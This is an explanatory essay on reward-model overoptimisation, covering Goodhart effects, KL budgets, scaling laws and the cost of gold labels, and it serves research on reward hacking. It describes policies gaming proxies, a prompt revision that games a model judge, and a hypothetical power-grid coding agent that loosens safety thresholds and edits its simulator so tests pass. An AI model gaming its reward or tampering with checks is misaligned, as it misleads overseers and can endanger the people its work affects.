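# The cost of finding where a proxy stops being trustworthy

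## Proxies, optimisation pressure and the turning point

Developers of AI systems rarely optimise directly for what people want, because measuring it is slow and expensive. Instead, they optimise for a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The score may come from a reward model (a neural network that predicts which of two outputs a person would choose), a suite of automatic tests, or another language model acting as a judge. Optimising for the proxy usually improves the system at first, but beyond some point it can make the system worse even though the score keeps rising.

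In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained a reward model on paid labellers' choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They then tuned a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They made a range of versions, from lightly to heavily tuned, and asked labellers to compare each version's summaries with ones that people had written. Light tuning improved the summaries. With heavier tuning, the labellers' approval fell further and further behind the reward model's prediction, and eventually labellers tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. By then, the language model summarised a post from a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and used the phrase "pls halp" in summaries about a landlord,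 a roommate and old scars.

The gold reward is the score that counts as the truth in a given study or deployment, which here was the labellers' preference. A gold label is one measurement of that reward, such as one labeller's verdict on one pair. A gold evaluator supplies these labels and is not used in the optimisation. It can be people, hidden tests or, in some studies, a larger model. The policy is the model being optimised, treated as a probability distribution over outputs, and the reference policy is that model before optimisation. Optimisation pressure is how hard the developer pushes the policy to score well on the proxy. The turning point is the amount of pressure past which the gold reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising, and going past it is called overoptimisation.

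The "gold" reward is a standard only by convention, and it can overstate how good an output is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that labellers sometimes choose outputs that only appear to match what they want, so there is a second gap between the gold reward and the real aim.

### Two ways of applying pressure, and a way to measure it

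The simpler method is best-of-n. The developer draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, but the model's weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Each round starts from the policy the previous round produced, so the model can end up far from where it started.

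Rewriting a system's instructions also applies optimisation pressure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a prompt revision that raised a model judge's pass rate for a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt contained vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

Researchers usually express the distance between the optimised and the reference policy as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a given prompt it is

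KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where π is the optimised policy, π₀ the reference policy, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words: take an output that the optimised policy produces, work out how many times likelier it has become than it was under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that discards half of its probability and doubles the rest has moved log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

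For best-of-n there is a closed formula. Rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, and let u be the share of them that a given output beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, so the distance grows very slowly with the number of draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula gives an upper bound rather than an exact value, because a language model can produce the same output more than once. If a model always wrote the same sentence, for example, the distance would be zero for every n.

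The formula does not depend on the quality of the proxy. Best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats from the reference policy whether the scorer is an excellent reward model or gives every output an arbitrary fixed number. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether its outputs have improved. KL values also aren't comparable between methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average proxy score, labellers rated summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally, yet the reinforcement-learning policy had moved farther. The "pls halp" summaries came from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, which best-of-n could not reach with any feasible number of draws. A KL budget, an upper limit on the divergence that a developer sets in advance, therefore has to be set for a particular method. Gao and colleagues, who measured gold reward against KL for both methods, give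 the same warning.

### Why selection flatters a noisy score

Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise unrelated to the output's quality. The output with the highest proxy score is then probably good, but noise has probably also raised its score, so the score overstates its quality. Stronger selection makes the overstatement larger.

When both parts follow a normal distribution, the size of the effect is exact. Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of an output whose proxy score is s:

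expected gold = average gold + (s − average proxy) × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. If noise and gold reward have equal variance, every point gained on the proxy brings half a point of gold reward. Working this through for best-of-n, in units of the gold reward's standard deviation and measured from the reference policy's average, gives:

| n | KL (nats) | Expected proxy gain | Expected gold gain |
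|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The gap widens from 1.1 to 3.0, so anyone who trusted the proxy would be badly misled about how good the system had become. But under this model more pressure always raises the gold reward, so there is no turning point to find. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in their experiments and concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

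### What makes the gold reward fall

One candidate is heavy-tailed error. A distribution has a heavy tail when the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. When the sum of two such quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous. So if a proxy score is the gold reward plus an error with a much heavier tail, the highest scores belong to outputs with huge errors and ordinary quality.

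In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) modelled a proxy whose error had a standard deviation only 1/256 of the gold reward's, so the proxy and the gold reward correlated almost perfectly across all candidates. When the error was normally distributed, harder selection kept improving the gold reward. When the error was the same size but followed a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution), and the gold reward was confined between 0 and 1, the gold reward rose, dropped sharply, and ended where it would have been with no selection at all. By their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting no more narrowly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Good average agreement between proxy and truth is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is accurate for the outputs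 that optimisation will pick.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of the result. If the error is independent of true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected true value returns to the reference policy's average as the score threshold rises. If the error is independent but light-tailed, the expected true value can grow without limit. To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, they sampled the scores of two open reward models on random strings and on text from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and close to normal on the chat model's text, so heavy tails are a doubtful explanation for the declines seen so far. This is only partly reassuring, because the light-tailed result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not.

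Once errors depend on quality, a turning point needs no exotic distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats problems with right and wrong answers, where the proxy's scores for each group follow a normal distribution. Let right answers score higher on average, and let the scores of wrong answers spread more widely. For small n the higher average wins and accuracy improves. For large n the best of the wrong answers overtakes the best of the right ones. The crossover comes at roughly

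n* = exp[ (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

which is an approximation to the turning point and not its exact location. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. A modest change in how the proxy scores wrong answers moves the turning point by a factor of 400, which is a good reason to distrust any guess at it from general impressions of the proxy's accuracy.

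Where a proxy makes errors matters as much as how many it makes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines proxies with deliberate faults, including one that reverses the ranking of only the best few per cent of outputs. When the fault is among the top-scoring outputs, results can look acceptable at small KL and collapse as KL grows. By contrast, a proxy that correctly identifies and orders roughly the top 40% of outputs comes close to the best achievable win rate. Gold labels on typical outputs will therefore do little to locate the turning point. The informative labels are on outputs that the proxy scores very highly, which the reference policy seldom produces.

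### Four Goodhart effects

The general idea goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and the familiar wording is that when a measure becomes a target it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four effects that the slogan runs together:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
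- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, much as the relation between altitude and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.
- Causal: intervening on the proxy, or on something connected to it, breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

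The noise model above is the regressional case. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in their curves mainly to the extremal case. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will push the policy to write answers so long that this is no longer true. They expected no adversarial effects from the models they used, but cautioned that their trends might break down once models became capable of producing such effects.

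### Someone has to pay for the other curve

The proxy score keeps rising past the turning point, so a developer can't locate the turning point from the proxy alone. Finding it requires gold labels collected at several levels of optimisation pressure, and those cost money. The training comparisons for the Reddit summariser alone took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Gao and colleagues judged human labels too expensive for their purpose, because the differences are small and a curve needs many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers.

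Gold labels also need interpreting. An imperfect proxy need not produce a peak at all because, as Wahi notes, a proxy that overstates every output by the same constant still ranks them perfectly. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could only explore numerically, the gold reward seemed to rise, fall and rise again, though there is a proof that the curve has at most one peak under certain conditions. The gold reward can also climb slowly for reasons unrelated to overoptimisation. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a proxy that gives a poor output a middling score can have this effect by stalling reinforcement learning near that output. A single gold score can also hide damage. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies, reports that task success rose while one kind of failure grew, which a developer waiting for the success rate to fall would have missed.

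### A range with three dimensions

Even a well-measured turning point holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. The validity range of a proxy is the set of optimisation pressures, tasks and models for which a better proxy score still means a better gold reward. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses a division much like this one when it names generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling.

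The curves above describe the effect of optimisation pressure, which depends on the proxy. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, than when they selected on their reward models.

Harder tasks can shrink the range over which a proxy is trustworthy, even if the proxy stays the same. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and has a false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers it passes) of 5%. On a task where half of the policy's answers are right, about 95% of the answers that pass are right. On a task where one answer in a hundred is right, the figure is about 17%. On real tasks, the false-accept rate may also change with difficulty.

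The last dimension is the model whose outputs the proxy judges. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from the model before reinforcement learning, and on 62.3% when the summaries came from the optimised model. Some of that drop may be because the optimised model's summaries were harder to tell apart. Labellers also agreed less with one another on them, at about 60% compared with 71% before, though the lower figure has a wide margin of error. On the same two sets, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from 57% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

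## KL budgets: how far a policy may move, and how much data that takes

A KL budget directly controls optimisation pressure. A budget far below the turning point, where gold reward starts to fall, forgoes improvement that the proxy could have delivered, while one far above it does not prevent over-optimisation. Choosing a budget therefore requires some knowledge of how gold reward changes with KL and how that curve depends on the proxy's training data.

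### The two measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning.

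They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, set the reference policy's average gold reward to zero, and searched for simple formulas that matched the curves. They settled on these:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

R is the gold reward. The coefficient a describes how fast R rises at first, and b describes how strongly it bends back down. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method.

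The gold reward R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the KL divergence is a²/4b² and the gain is a²/4b. The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

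The reinforcement-learning turning point is hard to estimate precisely because it depends exponentially on a/b. Raising a/b from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 100, so a 10% error in the ratio almost doubles the estimated budget. The same error shifts the best-of-n budget by 21%. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small movements, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

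A formula with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves after the fact, so the most convincing part of the study is a successful prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold reward followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated well from low KL to high, but they chose it after seeing all the data.

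Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, a confused sentence about a tornado highest among 100, and an answer about a pothole highest among 30,000. The gold model, itself only a stand-in for people, scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

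Proxy size mattered a good deal, and policy size much less. The coefficients changed smoothly as proxies grew, so a developer could measure a few small proxies and predict the peak gold reward for a larger one. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy, reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, though the larger policy started out better and gained less. A budget set on a small policy might therefore be reusable on a large one, although two policy sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

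Developers often use a penalty instead of a hard limit, training the policy to maximise the proxy score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL, a penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold reward. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping the run earlier would have done. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can keep a policy within a KL budget, but the developer still has to know what that budget should be.

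### The same hump without a reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct alignment methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). These methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Because there is no explicit proxy score to exploit, one might hope that the turning point would disappear.

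In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each model could move and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Under the looser limits, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

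The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula. When the data stop short of the peak, the two formulas give very different estimates of where it is.

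Policy size did matter in these experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy and kept the proxy fixed. In direct alignment, one network is both policy and proxy, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

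Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to how few answers the comparisons cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and labellers have compared only the first two and disagreed about which was better. DPO's training loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between those two answers and for one that always gives the third, which nobody has judged. In their experiments, the training loss was only weakly related to the win rate, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning of the decline.

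### How the budget should grow with the data

Every curve so far is for a proxy trained on a fixed amount of data. More comparisons should improve the proxy and justify a larger KL budget, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much larger. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation.

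Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Either the KL budget or the number of labels sets the limit, whichever is more restrictive, and a developer gains nothing by increasing only the other.

They derive this from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response in the pool a suitable candidate with probability p. This p describes how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. If p is close to 1, almost every comparison helps with every prompt, and if p is tiny, hardly any labelled response is relevant to a new one. The labeller chooses which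 pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. Under these assumptions, every policy that stays within the budget satisfies

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof has two independent parts, one for the budget and one for the data.

The budget part compares the optimised policy with the reference policy, which chooses among candidates without knowing their rewards. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift between two distributions that are K nats apart. For any positive number t, it gives

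t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimizes the right-hand side gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This also accounts for the early part of the measured curves, where the gold reward rises in proportion to the square root of KL.

For the data part, M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled response brings no gain on average. About 2pM of the labelled responses are candidates for the prompt at hand. Even a policy that knew their rewards exactly could only pick the best of them, and the best of N normal draws beats the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Within the model, this limit holds however the developer trains the proxy.

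Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the bound. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes about M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy then takes the highest-ranked candidate, or the best of a random subset if the budget is small. When the budget and the data are both large, the gain approaches the same expression with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels slow this convergence but don't change the form of the expression.

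### What one more nat costs

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K in proportion to log(pM). Turning the rule round gives the price of a budget in comparisons. By the upper bound, a budget of K nats is worth having only with at least about eᴷ/2p comparisons, so each extra nat takes 2.7 times as many. By the all-pairs construction it takes e²ᴷ/2p² comparisons, so each extra nat takes 7.4 times as many. With p = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, the figures are roughly:

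| KL budget (nats) | Matching n in best-of-n | Comparisons, by the upper bound | Comparisons, by the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 740 | 1.1 million |
| 7 | 3,000 | 5,500 | 60 million |
| 9 | 22,000 | 41,000 | 3.3 billion |

The two right-hand columns differ too much for a developer to choose a budget from the theory yet. With 50,000 comparisons, the budget could be anywhere from about 3.5 to about 9.2 nats, which corresponds to 85 to 27,000 draws in best-of-n. The budget also depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a stylised quantity and do not estimate.

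The data requirement rises even more steeply for a larger gain. Because the gain grows with the square root of a logarithm, doubling it means making the logarithm four times as large, which raises 2pM to about its fourth power. With p = 0.1 and 50,000 comparisons, 2pM is 10,000. Doubling the upper bound would require 2pM to reach 10¹⁶, which takes 50 quadrillion comparisons. Even a 10% increase would take about seven times as many comparisons.

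To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M, so returns almost certainly diminish very quickly.

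The √log M curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √log M. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, √log M was significantly better. If the gain grew in proportion to log M, doubling the gain would mean roughly squaring the number of comparisons, rather than raising it to the fourth power.

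The experiment also does not test the recommended budget. Aouad and colleagues compared the height of the peak with M, but did not check whether the KL at the peak grows like log M. Since they increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, their data don't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

Collecting labels in rounds might be cheaper. The theory assumes that the labeller picks all the pairs in advance, but developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues applied their reinforcement-learning formula to k such rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gold reward increases by b·d·log k. The turning point moves to k times its original d, so two rounds would double that distance and quadruple the KL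 budget. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail once k is large enough.

### How the same number of nats can hide different risks

A nat does not measure a fixed amount of optimisation, although these rules treat it as if it did. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, its KL grew with about the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A policy can also use up its KL budget on changes in phrasing that affect neither score.

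The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the reference policy produces some harmful output once in a million requests, and the optimised policy produces it once in a hundred but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence between them is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

KL divergence averages over outputs, so a large change in a small part of the distribution barely increases it. On a service with a million requests a day, a policy can go from one harmful output a day to ten thousand with less than half the KL of picking the better of two draws.

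Whether optimisation will push a policy towards such a change depends on how much proxy score the rare output earns. Kwa and colleagues proved that when proxy scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL from the reference policy. The policy puts probability c/t on outputs that score above t and otherwise matches the reference policy. Its average score rises by about c, however high t is. The KL is about c/t times log(1/P), where P is the reference policy's chance of scoring above t. In a light-tailed distribution, log(1/P) grows at least in proportion to t, so the KL stays well above zero, but in a heavy-tailed one it grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t increases. If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy gains almost no gold reward.

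The real reward models that they examined showed little sign of this problem. They searched for text that one open reward model would score as highly as possible. The best string they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would easily have discouraged it. Capping the score would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it would cause problems where the true stakes are extreme. For example, an agent trading shares under a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

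Small changes also add up when a system acts over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets insulin doses and the proxy puts too much weight on saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy at every step, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The problem does not arise for a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, but it will matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

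Finally, the reference policy may be a poor baseline, because it is usually an imitation of people, and a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to people. If people never take some action and the imitation takes it once in a thousand times, a policy identical to the imitation has a KL divergence of zero from it and an infinite one from people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a theorem about an idealised imitator, which can't rule out simple behaviour in situations it has never seen. A policy can therefore wait for a new situation that is easy to describe, and then pursue its reward almost without restraint while adding little KL divergence.

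More data barely helps, because new situations that are easy to describe keep turning up. According to the theorem, the safe budget grows more slowly with the amount of imitation data than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model and found signs of the same mechanism, with bad but not catastrophic results. They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, another common measure, which they argue would fail even if the imitation were perfect.

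### A divergence that charges more for rare outputs

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest comparing how often each policy reaches each situation (its occupancy measure) instead of comparing the policies' choices step by step. They also suggest replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the one-in-a-million output example, KL is 0.08 and chi-squared is about 100.

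The second change comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward on the reference policy's own behaviour, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. Then

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

If the bracket is positive, the gold reward must have improved. This is useful because the developer needs gold labels only on the reference policy's behaviour, where they are easiest to collect.

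However, the bound is very conservative. For best-of-n, chi-squared is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows in proportion to n, whereas KL grows with log n. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement from best-of-10 only when the correlation r exceeds 0.67. That threshold rises to 0.93 for best-of-100 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000. Few learned reward models are likely to correlate that closely with human judgments, and noise in human labels would make it hard to prove that one did.

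The experiments support moving the penalty from individual steps to the occupancy measure more clearly than they support replacing KL with chi-squared. In the diabetes simulator, the reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) and the best policy under a step-by-step KL penalty scored −73.4, so the penalty prevented disaster but allowed no improvement. With a KL penalty on the occupancy measure the score was −48.9, and with chi-squared it was −47.6. Training on the true reward gave −43.4. For a language model, chi-squared reached 16.9 and KL 16.8, a difference well within the variation between runs. Each penalty's figure is for the strength that did best on the true reward, so a developer would need gold labels to choose the strength and repeat the result.

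Some researchers would rather have no KL limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a debate about reasoning models, which developers train on problems with automatically checkable answers. The standard method includes a KL penalty, which critics consider needlessly restrictive for long chains of reasoning. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing the penalty made relatively little difference to the performance of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One would expect this result when the check is close to the real goal, and it doesn't show what would happen with a less accurate proxy.

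Similar evidence exists for learned reward models. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy did much worse without a KL penalty than with one, but a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model moved far from the reference policy and still performed well. Moving far is therefore harmful only when the proxy overrates the outputs the policy reaches. A KL budget is a crude precaution for developers who do not know which outputs the proxy overrates.

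### Levelling off or collapse

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, going over budget is wasteful but not harmful, because the bound levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from a similar model and reaches a much grimmer conclusion. It considers an agent capable enough to find the highest-scoring policy on a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes. Unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, this agent does worse than one that acts at random.

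The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. The proxy counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch either fault after noticing it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

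The theorem puts a lower limit on the information the proxy needs:

information ≥ D / (attainability)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is divided by attainability because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify a long list of alternatives. Suppose rewards run up to 1, an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, which takes at least 2.3 billion comparisons because each provides at most one bit.

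The result depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that attainability would stay just as low because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This argument is the most doubtful step, because a broad group of similar outcomes should usually be easier to reach than any one of its members, and the information requirement falls as attainability rises.

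The two models differ on overshooting because they rest on different assumptions about what lies beyond the data. Aouad and colleagues assume that a response nobody has compared is on average as good as the reference policy's usual choice, so following a worthless proxy does no harm. Marklund and colleagues assume that pursuing an arbitrary goal turns out far worse than behaving aimlessly, which leaves the world much as it was. Language models can resemble either case. Best-of-n can only pick from text that the reference policy already writes, most of which is reasonable. Reinforcement learning can reach text that the reference policy would almost never write, such as the "pls halp" summaries, and the gold reward can then fall much further.

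Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some level of KL-limited optimisation will beat the uninformed baseline, however little information the designer can convey. The proof gives no way to calculate that level, so a developer still has to find it by measurement.

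## How many true labels it takes to find the turning point

The number of true labels needed to find the turning point depends on how precisely the developer needs to locate it and whether they are worried about a lower average or a rare disaster.

### Telling two settings apart

Suppose best-of-n follows the fitted curve R(d) = d(a − bd), where R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The curve is a parabola, so a developer who misses the peak by a distance e loses exactly

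loss = b e²

To confirm that the peak is better than a setting at distance e, the developer has to detect a difference of b e² between two noisy averages. Let s be the standard deviation of gold scores, and let the developer buy m labels at each setting. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of s√(2/m). By the usual convention, a test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. That requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

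m = 2 (2.8)² s² / (b² e⁴)

With s = 1 and b = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Distance from the peak, e | Gold reward lost | Labels at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 98 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 25,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 400,000 |

Halving the distance takes 16 times as many labels, which raises 1,570 labels to about 25,000. At five minutes a label, the labeling time goes from about 130 hours to a full working year. The developer has to do this labeling at both settings.

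Finding the exact peak matters little when the curve is smooth. With a = 0.6, the peak is at d = 3 (9 nats), where the gain is 0.9. Stopping at d = 2 or d = 4 still gives eight-ninths of that gain. In best-of-n, d = 2 corresponds to about 150 draws, d = 3 to 22,000 and d = 4 to 24 million, so a developer who uses 150 draws instead of 22,000 loses only a ninth of the gain. Errors matter even less on the reinforcement-learning curve. A 10% error in its ratio a/b can nearly double the estimated KL budget, as in the earlier example, but using the doubled budget loses only 5.5% of the gain.

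A sharp collapse would do more harm, but it is easier to see. With 16 labels at each setting, a developer can detect a drop of one standard deviation.

A developer who trusts the parabola can locate its peak with far fewer labels by labelling well away from it. The developer guesses where the peak is, then labels one setting a distance h below the guess and another h above it. If the true peak is δ higher than the guess, the upper setting beats the lower one by 4bhδ. This difference is proportional to δ rather than its square, so it is much easier to detect. With h = 2 and δ = 0.5, it takes 98 labels at each setting instead of 25,000. The reduction depends entirely on the assumed symmetry, which the reinforcement-learning curve lacks. The developer also has to produce outputs from well past the peak, which would take too many draws with best-of-n if the peak is already at 22,000.

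Flat curves also produce false peaks. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated proxies whose errors followed a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal. They prove that with such errors the gold reward rises and levels off but never falls. Some of the simulated curves still peaked in the middle, even with 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting.

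### Rare failures take a different count

Average scores are a poor way to look for rare, severe failures. Suppose a failure lowers gold reward by 10 standard deviations and happens once in 10,000 outputs. Such failures lower the average by 0.001 standard deviations, so a developer comparing averages would need almost 16 million labels at each setting to notice them.

Counting failures takes far fewer labels. If failures occur independently at rate p, the chance of seeing none in m labelled outputs is (1 − p)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. A developer who finds no failures in m outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/m. Showing a rate under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled outputs with no failures. If the developer finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/m, and showing the same rate takes about 47,000 labels.

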